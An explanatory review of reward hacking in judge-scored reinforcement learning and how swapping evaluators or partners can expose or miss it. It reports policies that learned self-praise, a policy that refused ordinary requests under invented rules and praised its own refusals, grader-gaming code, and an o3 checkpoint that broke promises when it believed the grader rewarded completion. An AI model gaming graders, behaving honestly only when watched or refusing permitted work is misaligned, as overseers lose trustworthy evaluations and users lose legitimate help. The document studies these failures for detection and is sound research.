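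A fixed judge's average bias can change as the answers it scores change. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias that depends on the answer, and noise. They built a deliberately biased judge by adding 0.5 to an ordinary LLM judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. If 2% of answers praise themselves, the average bias is 0.01. If training raises that share to 90%, the average bias rises to 0.45.

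The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to find a feature sooner when good answers already contained it more often than bad ones. In those cases, training reinforced the feature along with the good answers before the bonus itself had much effect.

The gold judge's bias can drift in the same way. Suppose a policy starts to organise its answers under headings, which helps readers, and true quality rises from 5 to 6. The score from a training judge that always adds 1 point rises from 6 to 7. The score from a gold judge that was accurate at first but takes off 2 points for heavy formatting falls from 5 to 4. The curves diverge as they would under reward hacking, even though the policy has improved.

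For this reason Yang and colleagues also looked at what the policy wrote. Answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer hit the length limit. A reader can see these faults without relying on either judge. When the judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600, it accepted 43.4% of the science criteria when the gold judge rejected them, and the reverse happened for only 0.1%. An overly strict gold judge could explain this imbalance, but not the placeholder lists.

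### Dropping criteria during training

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to the rubric staying the same. If a tidy summary always earns credit for "well organised", the policy can learn to put one at the top of every answer. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed, but an answer that is better in many ways still scores well.

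The table shows average results over steps 400 to 600 for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Field and training rubric | Gold score | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 28.2 | 40.3 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 30.1 | 38.4 |
| Science, all criteria | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| Science, about half dropped | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropout slows the decline but leaves most of the gap in place. It hardly changes a run's best score, which in medicine was 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5 would have given a much better model than training to step 600 with dropout. Dropout is most useful when no gold judge is available to find the peak.

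The medical improvement may also be luck. Nearly every result comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with half of the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, while the policy without dropout averaged 23.2. The two runs used identical settings but differed by 3 points, which is more than the 2-point gain in the table. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

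Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If two criteria are near-copies and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same trick. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together. In the published comparison, it raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, but comparing the earlier pair of runs instead gives a loss of 1.1 points.

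Dropout can't fix an omission in the rubric, because each reduced rubric contains only criteria from the full one. The policy still receives no penalty for a fault that no criterion mentions.

### Choosing a replacement

The replacement should come from a different model family than the training judge and, preferably, the policy. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. Judges tended to make this error more often for their own answers than for those of unrelated models, even when a program could check the criterion. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make it for its own answers, although it judged 97% of criteria correctly. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, while Llama judges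 showed no self-preference.

If a judge favours one model family by a constant amount, that preference cancels when the baseline's score is subtracted from the policy's, because both normally belong to the same family. It does not cancel if training has made the policy write more like the judge. GPT-4o shaped SOTOPIA-RL's training, so that agent's gain under Claude is better evidence of improvement than its slightly larger gain under GPT-4.

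A panel of several families reduces such preferences, but adds less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label sentence pairs that 100 people had also labelled. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. With r at 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes and three are worth 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. If judges of medical answers are similarly correlated, a unanimous rejection by Mahmoud's panel is good evidence of an error but far from proof.

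A replacement also has to be good at the particular task. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on criteria that other models had disputed. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, ranged from 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o to 85% for OpenAI's o3. Its lead is partly circular, because it was one of the two models that settled the reference labels. Still, a well-known general model can be little better than guessing on the hard cases. If the replacement is weaker than the training judge, a gain that disappears under the replacement is impossible to interpret.

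An evaluator that is accurate on the baseline's answers may be less accurate on the policy's, because training changes them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the harm from a judge's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. It recommends measuring wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. In one study it cites, a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models.

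The grading prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 reached 82% accuracy when it graded one criterion per call and gave its reasons first. It reached 70% when it graded the whole list at once with reasons, and 63% without them. Three judges' pass rates for the same set of answers ranged from 55% to 80% with the cheapest method and from 62% to 74% with the best. Grading criteria separately doesn't always help, though. It changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison.

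It is best to keep the training prompt for the first swap, so that only the model changes, and then to repeat the test with a different prompt. The second test can catch a policy that exploits the prompt's rules. Under the instructions shared by Mahmoud and colleagues' judges, if a criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", an answer needs to mention only one of them. A policy that learned to name a single example every time would get full credit on those criteria from all four judges in a run.

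A tester can keep the original rubric, use one that other people wrote, or do without one. Keeping the original isolates the judge's errors. An independent rubric, such as HealthBench's, can reveal omissions unless its writers overlooked the same things. Judging without a rubric may catch qualities that nobody thought to list. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares evaluation methods for legal work, suggests that experienced lawyers can recognise persuasive force or strategic judgement but find these hard to specify in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) presents a training method meant to close such gaps by comparing pairs of answers and turning the differences into new criteria. The method improved scores on test sets with only human-written rubrics. But once criteria from a comparison become part of the reward, the final test needs criteria from another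 source.

Choosing between pairwise comparison and rubric scoring involves a similar compromise. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reviews a study in which lawyers' pairwise choices put answers of known quality in almost perfect order, while their rubric scores barely ordered them. A GPT-5.4 judge also came closer to the lawyers' rankings when it compared pairs. However, a preference alone doesn't show a tester which criteria account for a lost gain. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges favoured their own answers much more strongly in pairwise comparisons than in rubric scoring.

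Pairwise comparison can also miss reward hacking completely. Wang and colleagues found that the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, down from 31.7 before training. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers in pairs, the same policy scored 10.5, slightly above the baseline's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits the policy had learned raised its score with the pairwise judge.

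## When the replacement evaluator shares the error

The policy that learned to praise itself exploited one pairwise judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues describe a policy that stopped doing its tasks and still scored highly with two judges that had not scored it during training. In the earlier decomposition, nearly all of its gain was error shared by the training and replacement evaluators.

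### Two judges that rewarded refusals

The experiment follows Gao's design, with language models as judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores. Some of these small judges gave a score without reasoning first. The team trained the others, called reasoning judges, to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before giving a score. The team then used the small judges to train three policies, built from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

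With the non-reasoning judges, the swap exposed over-optimisation as intended. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, but the gold judge's scores had dropped sharply by the end of training. Larger training judges delayed the drop and raised the peak gold score before it, but neither the largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, nor a KL penalty prevented it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. In the 100 examples the team inspected, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge consistently turned down ordinary requests, invented a rule that forbade them and added a note approving of its own refusal. Anyone looking only at the two curves would have missed this and concluded that training had succeeded.

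The team had expected some manipulation, because earlier trial runs had produced it, and the judge's prompt already contained rules against it. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

They then tested the policy on Arena-Hard, which differs from the training setup in several ways.

| | Training judge | Gold judge | Arena-Hard judge |
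|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4.1 |
| Task | Score one answer from 0 to 9 | Score one answer from 0 to 9 | Compare two answers |
| Requests | Training set | Held-out requests from the same collection | The benchmark's own |

In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of the benchmark's reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. But the policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both. Its answers restated the user's request with extra requirements, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own.

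### What the judges had in common

The gold judge exposed some of these policies and not others. The training judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers does not support the explanation that the successful policies came from more accurate training judges. The agreement figures below are out of 100.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did the gold score fall? |
|---|---|---|
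| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | No |

The 4-billion-parameter judge in the fifth row agreed with the gold judge less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge did, yet only the smaller judge's policy fooled the gold judge. The judges in the last two rows had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues conclude that a training judge needs access to this reasoning to produce policies that the gold judge rates highly. But at least one of those policies was refusing to work, so the small judges may also have acquired the gold judge's blind spots when they learned to reason like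 it. This would explain why the same outputs fooled both the small judges and the gold judge.

Another possibility is that a weak judge has so many errors that the policy exploits those first. A better judge has fewer of them, so training continues until the policy finds an exploit that also works on strong judges. The results for different amounts of reasoning fit both explanations. The gold judge exposed over-optimisation more clearly when the 8-billion-parameter training judge had learned from reasoning averaging 43 tokens than when the average was 200, and the problem seemed to disappear at about 980. Under either explanation, improving the training judge removed the errors that a swap could detect but left some undetectable ones.

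Neither explanation accounts for GPT-4.1 sharing the error, since it was not used to train the small judges. It comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the two may share training data or methods. Any language model that reads an answer as part of its prompt may also mistake claims in the answer for facts about the task. The experiment can't separate these causes. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge. Running it would have helped, but the team chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce.

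The effect did not appear in every run. The policies built from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, which the team attributes to differences between the starting models. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced the rise and fall in gold score already described. A Qwen3 reasoning judge without fine-tuning led to very little improvement of any kind. These runs show that a policy can learn to fool several judges at once, but they do not establish how often this happens in practice.

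### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

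Some of this agreement comes from shared origins, since models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But on the smaller leaderboard, accuracy mattered more. In the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a company adds only 2.2 points. On the larger leaderboard the two effects are about equal, at 5.0 points for accuracy and 6.6 for a shared company. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. A tester who picked these two as independent evaluators would in effect be using the same evaluator twice.

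Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. They used a different measure, which corrects for accuracy and uses the probability that a model gives to every option. These findings weaken the cross-check, since testers naturally choose strong models as replacement evaluators.

A formula shows how much damage the overlap does. Let p be the share of bad answers that the training evaluator accepts, q the share that the replacement accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

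p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call this false agreement. In the invented examples below, the training evaluator accepts 20% of bad answers.

| Replacement accepts | Correlation | Both accept | Training evaluator's wrong acceptances that survive the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 5.6% | 28% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 4.4% | 22% |
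| 5% | 0.3 | 3.6% | 18% |

Halving the replacement's error rate helps more than cutting the correlation by a third. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when 15 open-weight models from five families judged true and false statements. They used simple classifiers called probes to read many of the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. With the models' written verdicts, two models accepted the same false statement 13.3% of the time.

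A tester should therefore choose a replacement evaluator first for its accuracy on the task and second for its model family. Using a different family still reduces self-preference, which these experiments with fixed statements did not involve.

The same trick can work on several model families to very different degrees. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which researchers gave judges responses with no real content, such as a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. If a policy had learned this trick against the Llama judge, most of the false gain would have remained under the Qwen judge, but switching to o1 would have exposed it.

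All these rates come from fixed sets of answers, but training can change how much two evaluators' errors overlap, as well as how accurate the evaluators are. Suppose only 1% of bad answers fool both evaluators. If the policy learns to write only that kind, the replacement will accept everything it writes. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed test sets understate the problem, and note that nobody has measured it directly during reinforcement learning.

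### Length, style and ensembles

If both evaluators prefer long answers, or the style of a particular model family, a false gain can also still appear after the swap, without any deception. Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Every judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Some judges overrated models from their own company even more.

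Statistical corrections for style help only with the features they include. Arena-Hard has an option that adjusts its scores for features such as length and formatting. The policy trained on pairwise comparisons had a win rate above 95% without this adjustment and still won 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts with it, so most of its advantage came from something the correction did not measure.

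Rephrasing is a more general check. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained a policy against a reward model that scored individual steps of reasoning. When they rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. A tester could apply this check to negotiations by having an unrelated model restate both the policy's and the baseline's utterances in plain words and at similar length, then scoring the new transcripts. If the gain shrinks, wording accounted for part of it. Some of the lost gain may reflect real quality, since clear wording also helps a buyer, and the rephrasing model may introduce mistakes.

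Using several evaluators at once is an older remedy. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. To see why, suppose five reward models score each reply and the policy receives the lowest score. A trick that fools only one model does not raise the reward, because another model gives a lower score. But if all five overrate padding by 0.2 points, the lowest score is also 0.2 points too high.

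Panels of LLM judges have the same limit, which is why Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes. On two of his three datasets, the best single judge was clearly more accurate than the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when they used the correct answers.

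### Policies that adapt to the expected grader

The policies described so far learned habits that happened to work on several evaluators. A more capable policy could instead work out what the current evaluator rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one.

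To tell the two apart, the team from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise the test.

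They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that had no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewarded. The model also sided more with the grader as training went on in 14 coding evaluations, where the beliefs were about harmless matters such as the choice of quotation marks. When the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, its behaviour changed comparatively little during training. The shift toward the grader was stronger on some evaluations than others, and the results do not cover the released model, which did receive safety training.

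If the new evaluator scores saved transcripts, such a policy cannot adapt to it, because the policy has already finished writing. It can only guess beforehand what graders tend to like, or pick up clues about the grading. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model found a grading script in its working directory and added irrelevant code to satisfy it. The test environment should therefore contain nothing that reveals how or by whom the transcripts will be scored.

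Even with these precautions, the cross-check can miss a problem. Suppose Ana bargains honestly whenever she expects a grader to read the transcript, and lies about the bicycle's condition when she doesn't. If the cross-check looked like a test, she would bargain honestly throughout it. Every evaluator would score her transcripts correctly and her gain would survive every change of evaluator, but none of the transcripts would contain the lies.

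### Does training on many evaluators weaken the test?

Training with several evaluators should protect against many errors that only one of them makes, but these are the errors that a later swap can detect. If the replacement evaluator shares most of the remaining errors, the gain will survive the swap whether or not the policy has improved.

Some invented probabilities show the effect. Suppose a real gain survives a swap 90% of the time. After training with one evaluator, a false gain survives 30% of the time, and the tester starts out 50% confident that the gain is real. A successful swap raises this to 75%. After training with five evaluators, a false gain survives 80% of the time, because the policy could not have relied on a quirk of just one. The tester starts out more confident, say at 70%, and a successful swap raises this only to 72%. The final confidence is similar in both cases,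 but in the second nearly all of it comes from an assumption about the training method. If five similar evaluators do little to prevent reward hacking, the tester should have started nearer to 50%, and the swap would have raised that only to 53%.

Varied training might also favour reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a paper from Apollo Research and collaborators published in December 2026, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. As a simplified example, suppose a policy trains for 1,000 episodes, split evenly among ten graders with different quirks. A habit that exploits one quirk is useful in 100 episodes, while working out what the current grader rewards is useful in all 1,000. If each useful episode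 multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 1.01, the odds of the habit grow about 2.7-fold and those of the general strategy about 21,000-fold. The general strategy can therefore overtake the habit even if it starts out thousands of times rarer.

The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which sufficiently diverse training can produce reward-seeking even when its initial probability is very low. Højmark and colleagues add that wider training may not remove reward-seeking once it exists, because a policy that correctly predicts its graders gets the same reward as one that does what the developers intend.

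There is little direct evidence. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the contrastive-belief experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect seen in o3. The arguments about varied training concern many environments, which is not quite the same as many evaluators scoring one kind of conversation. Gupta and Joshi report that, as of September 2026, two methods for combining correlated judges had been tested only outside reinforcement learning. So the statistical argument is sound if the remaining errors are shared, but nobody has trained one policy with a single judge and another with several and compared what a swap reveals about each. Until somebody does, the safest course is to keep at least one accurate and clearly different evaluator out of training.

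### Planting a known error

One difficulty in all these experiments is that nobody knows the evaluators' true errors. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in CHERRL, the test environment for their experiments with a deliberately biased judge. CHERRL records the ordinary judge's score and the planted bonus separately, so researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus and what happens to the rest of the score. Wang and colleagues count hacking as starting at the step when both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature pass set thresholds. To reduce the influence of any one pair of thresholds, they try 12 pairs and use the most common result.

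A planted error can show how well a replacement evaluator works. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy had roughly matched its own baseline, but it outscored a policy trained on the same tasks without the bonus by 10.5 to 8.5, so someone choosing between them on that benchmark would have picked the hacked one. On WritingBench, another general benchmark, the properly trained policy scored higher, by 4.4 to 3.9. Before a real cross-check, a tester could run the same trial by training a small policy with a planted bonus and checking whether the intended replacement evaluator scores it lower than a policy trained without the bonus.

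A replacement evaluator that passes that trial may still share the real training judge's natural errors. The trial only shows whether the replacement, which does not apply the planted bonus itself, can detect that particular error in another evaluator's scoring.

The same team built an auditing agent, a language model that searches training logs for signs of hacking. It has access to the tasks, rubrics, answers, step numbers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares answers from early and late in training, identifies a feature that may have changed, counts how often that feature occurs, and narrows down when the increase began. In the six runs with hacking, its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average and 82 at most. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

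Comparing early and late answers gives the auditor an advantage over an ordinary judge. It can detect that self-praise has gone from rare to universal, even if it would give each self-praising answer a high mark. However, each run had only one planted error, and the comparison covered only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it cannot show how often the auditor raises false alarms.

### Reading the answers

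Language models can also look for hacking in individual transcripts. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether each of about 5,000 responses showed reward hacking. The best were right about 93% of the time. A model that gives an answer a high score for quality may still flag it when told to look for exploitation, as these models were.

The four strongest detectors with results for every dataset did much worse on long records of agents using tools, where their accuracy was 11 to 16 percentage points lower and the share of hacking they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. False alarms are also a problem when hacking is rare. The most cautious detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses. If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain hacking, that rate would produce about 22 false alarms, so most of the flagged transcripts would be clean. A person can use the flags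 to choose which transcripts to read first, but the number of flags is not a reliable estimate of how much hacking there is.

Another way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers is to look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of statements of which exactly one was true. For Ana's sale, one statement could be that she got at least 180 dollars and the other that she did not. If two evaluators each accept both statements, they must share an error. In the experiments, this check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It misses every case in which both evaluators accept the false statement and reject the true one, so evaluators that show no contradictions may still share errors.

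Reading the refusing policy's answers was enough to reveal the error. The gold score suddenly climbing much faster after hundreds of steps of slow progress was a warning sign, as was an 8-billion-parameter model outscoring much stronger models at creative writing. It makes sense to read transcripts from before and after such a jump in the gold score, including some chosen at random and some with the largest increases.

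The number of transcripts to read depends on how common the behaviour is. If a trick appears in 5% of conversations, reading 59 randomly chosen transcripts gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it appears in 1%, the reader needs about 300. This assumes the reader will recognise the trick. A refusal to write an essay is easy to recognise, but every evaluator might overrate a slightly warmer tone by a fifth of a point, and the reader would probably see that tone as ordinary politeness.

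## Replacing the conversation partner

A policy can overfit to its conversation partner even if the evaluator never makes a mistake. The evaluator only scores conversations that take place, and the partner's replies help determine which ones do.

### How accurate scores can reward the wrong strategy

Suppose the evaluator's score is the amount of money Ana makes, with an unsold bicycle counted as zero. She can either repeat her price of 200 dollars until the buyer accepts, or ask questions and reliably sell for 190. The training partner always gives in, so repeating the price earns 200 and training reinforces it. If a share w of real buyers walk away from a seller who only repeats her price, that strategy earns 200 × (1 − w) on average, which is less than 190 once w exceeds 5%. Above that share, training selects the worse strategy because the training partner never walks away, even though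 the evaluator scores every sale correctly.

A policy may also do badly with new partners because its training did not include some of the ways they behave. A single training run by Suh and colleagues includes about 100,000 simulated conversations, but if no simulated user ever leaves early, the policy cannot learn from them what makes people leave.

Exploitation and lack of practice both make the gain shrink when the partner changes, but scores with the original partner can help tell them apart. A policy that exploits its partner should score higher there than a generally better policy does, while one that only lacks practice with other partners should have an unremarkable score.

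### Strangers in dialogue systems and games

Developers of dialogue systems faced this problem long before large language models. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) tested strategies with simulated users different from those used in training. A strategy trained with a crude simulated user could do well with that user and fail with a more sophisticated one.

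In games the score is exact, so any drop in score with a new partner must come from the change of partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two players that train together soon settle on one of the nine and score the full point every time. Players from separate training runs have usually settled on different levers. If each run picks one of the nine at random, two such players match one time in nine and score 0.11 points on average. They would score much more if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but training together gives them no reason to choose it.

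Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, ran a similar test with people. They used a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents that trained with copies of themselves played very well together. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that model. With real people, the ranking was the same but the difference was smaller.

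### Joint-policy correlation

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of this kind of overfitting called joint-policy correlation. The tester repeats the same training several times with different random seeds, and each run produces a pair of players. The tester then matches the first player from every run with the second player from every run. If D is the average score of players that trained together, and O is the average score of players from different runs, the proportional loss is

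(D − O) / D.

The same calculation works for policies trained with different fixed partners. Suppose one Ana trained with an agreeable Ben, and another trained with a demanding Ben who leaves unless she gives him a good reason to stay. The scores below are invented.

| | Agreeable Ben | Demanding Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana trained with agreeable Ben | 8 | 4 |
| Ana trained with demanding Ben | 8 | 7 |

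D is (8 + 7) / 2 = 7.5 and O is (4 + 8) / 2 = 6, so the loss is 1.5 / 7.5, or 20%.

Unlike a single swap, this design can distinguish overfitting from a harder partner. Each Ben appears once in D and once in O, so his difficulty cancels out. If the demanding Ben lowered every seller's score by another point, D and O would both fall by half a point, and the difference would still be 1.5. But the design requires at least two training runs.

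The formula also uses raw scores, which makes the loss look small if untrained policies already score well. Suppose an untrained Ana scores 5 with the agreeable Ben and 4 with the demanding one, an average of 4.5. The average gain is then 3 with the training partner and 1.5 with the other, so half of the gain has disappeared, whereas the formula gives a loss of a fifth. The average also hides a difference between the two policies. The Ana who trained with the agreeable Ben loses her whole gain with the demanding one, while the other Ana gains 3 points with both, so it is worth publishing the whole table along with the summary figure.

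Lanctot and colleagues found that overfitting got worse as players could observe less of their environment. Conversations may be especially prone to overfitting because neither Ana nor Ben can see the other's limit.

### One assistant, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with four different simulated users and kept everything else the same. All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three of them were role-playing:

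- The plain version received a summary of what the user wanted and wrote every message itself.
- Another version began with a real person's opening message and improvised the rest.
- The persona version also began with a real message, and sometimes received instructions to be impatient, go off on tangents or type carelessly.

The fourth simulator was the model fine-tuned on the human side of about 269,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models, so it learned to predict what people write next.

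They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. Each assistant wrote the next response in an existing conversation, and three LLM judges that had not supplied the training reward checked it against a list of criteria. The assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. The win rate was 59.9% with a real opening message, 61.3% with personas, and 68.4% with the fine-tuned simulator. The order was the same for a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, with win rates from 54.9% to 67.0%, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of training runs.

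WildBench doesn't have a live partner, so Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulator. They added a fifth simulator, fine-tuned on a later collection of chats and not used to train the assistants. The table shows gains over the untrained assistant, calculated from the published scores, which are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Partner in the test | Untrained assistant's score | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
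|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 68.5 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Real openings | 63.3 | 19.6 | 23.5 | 23.0 | 24.2 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 12.0 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Later fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 15.7 | 21.7 |

The assistant trained with plain role-play keeps 60% of its gain when it is tested with the fine-tuned simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator has the highest score in every row, including the three with role-playing partners it was not trained with. For the four simulators used in training, Lanctot's formula gives a loss of only 2.6%, or about 10% if it uses gains instead of raw scores. Neither figure shows the 40% loss in the first column of gains.

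Suh and colleagues conclude that the assistants trained with role-players had adapted to a narrow set of simulator-specific behaviours. This looks more like a lack of practice with other behaviours than exploitation of the role-players. With the plain role-player, the assistant trained on it scored 88.5, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. Another assistant, trained without a simulated user by writing single responses to real conversation histories, scored 87.8 with the same partner. A score of 88.5 is therefore about what a good assistant gets with this partner. The weakness appears only when the user withholds information or writes ambiguously, as the fine-tuned simulator tends to do. A small exploit could still go undetected because the scores are so close to the maximum.

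Longer conversations make the problem easier to see. Suh and colleagues compared, turn by turn, an assistant trained on role-play with real openings and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. When the role-playing partner was used for testing, the gap between their scores stayed about the same across turns. With the fine-tuned simulator as partner, both assistants scored lower in later turns, but the one trained on role-play declined faster. A cross-check limited to one or two exchanges could miss most of this difference.

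### What happened with people

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people online to work on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person talked to two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better response each time. The conversation continued from the chosen response.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
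|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-play against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator against trained with plain role-play | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

Suh and colleagues suggest that tests across simulators can be a practical proxy for how well an assistant generalises to people. The tests identified the better of the two trained assistants, but a random guess would have been right half the time. The other role-play assistants were not in the user study, so we don't know whether people would have ranked all four the way the simulators did.

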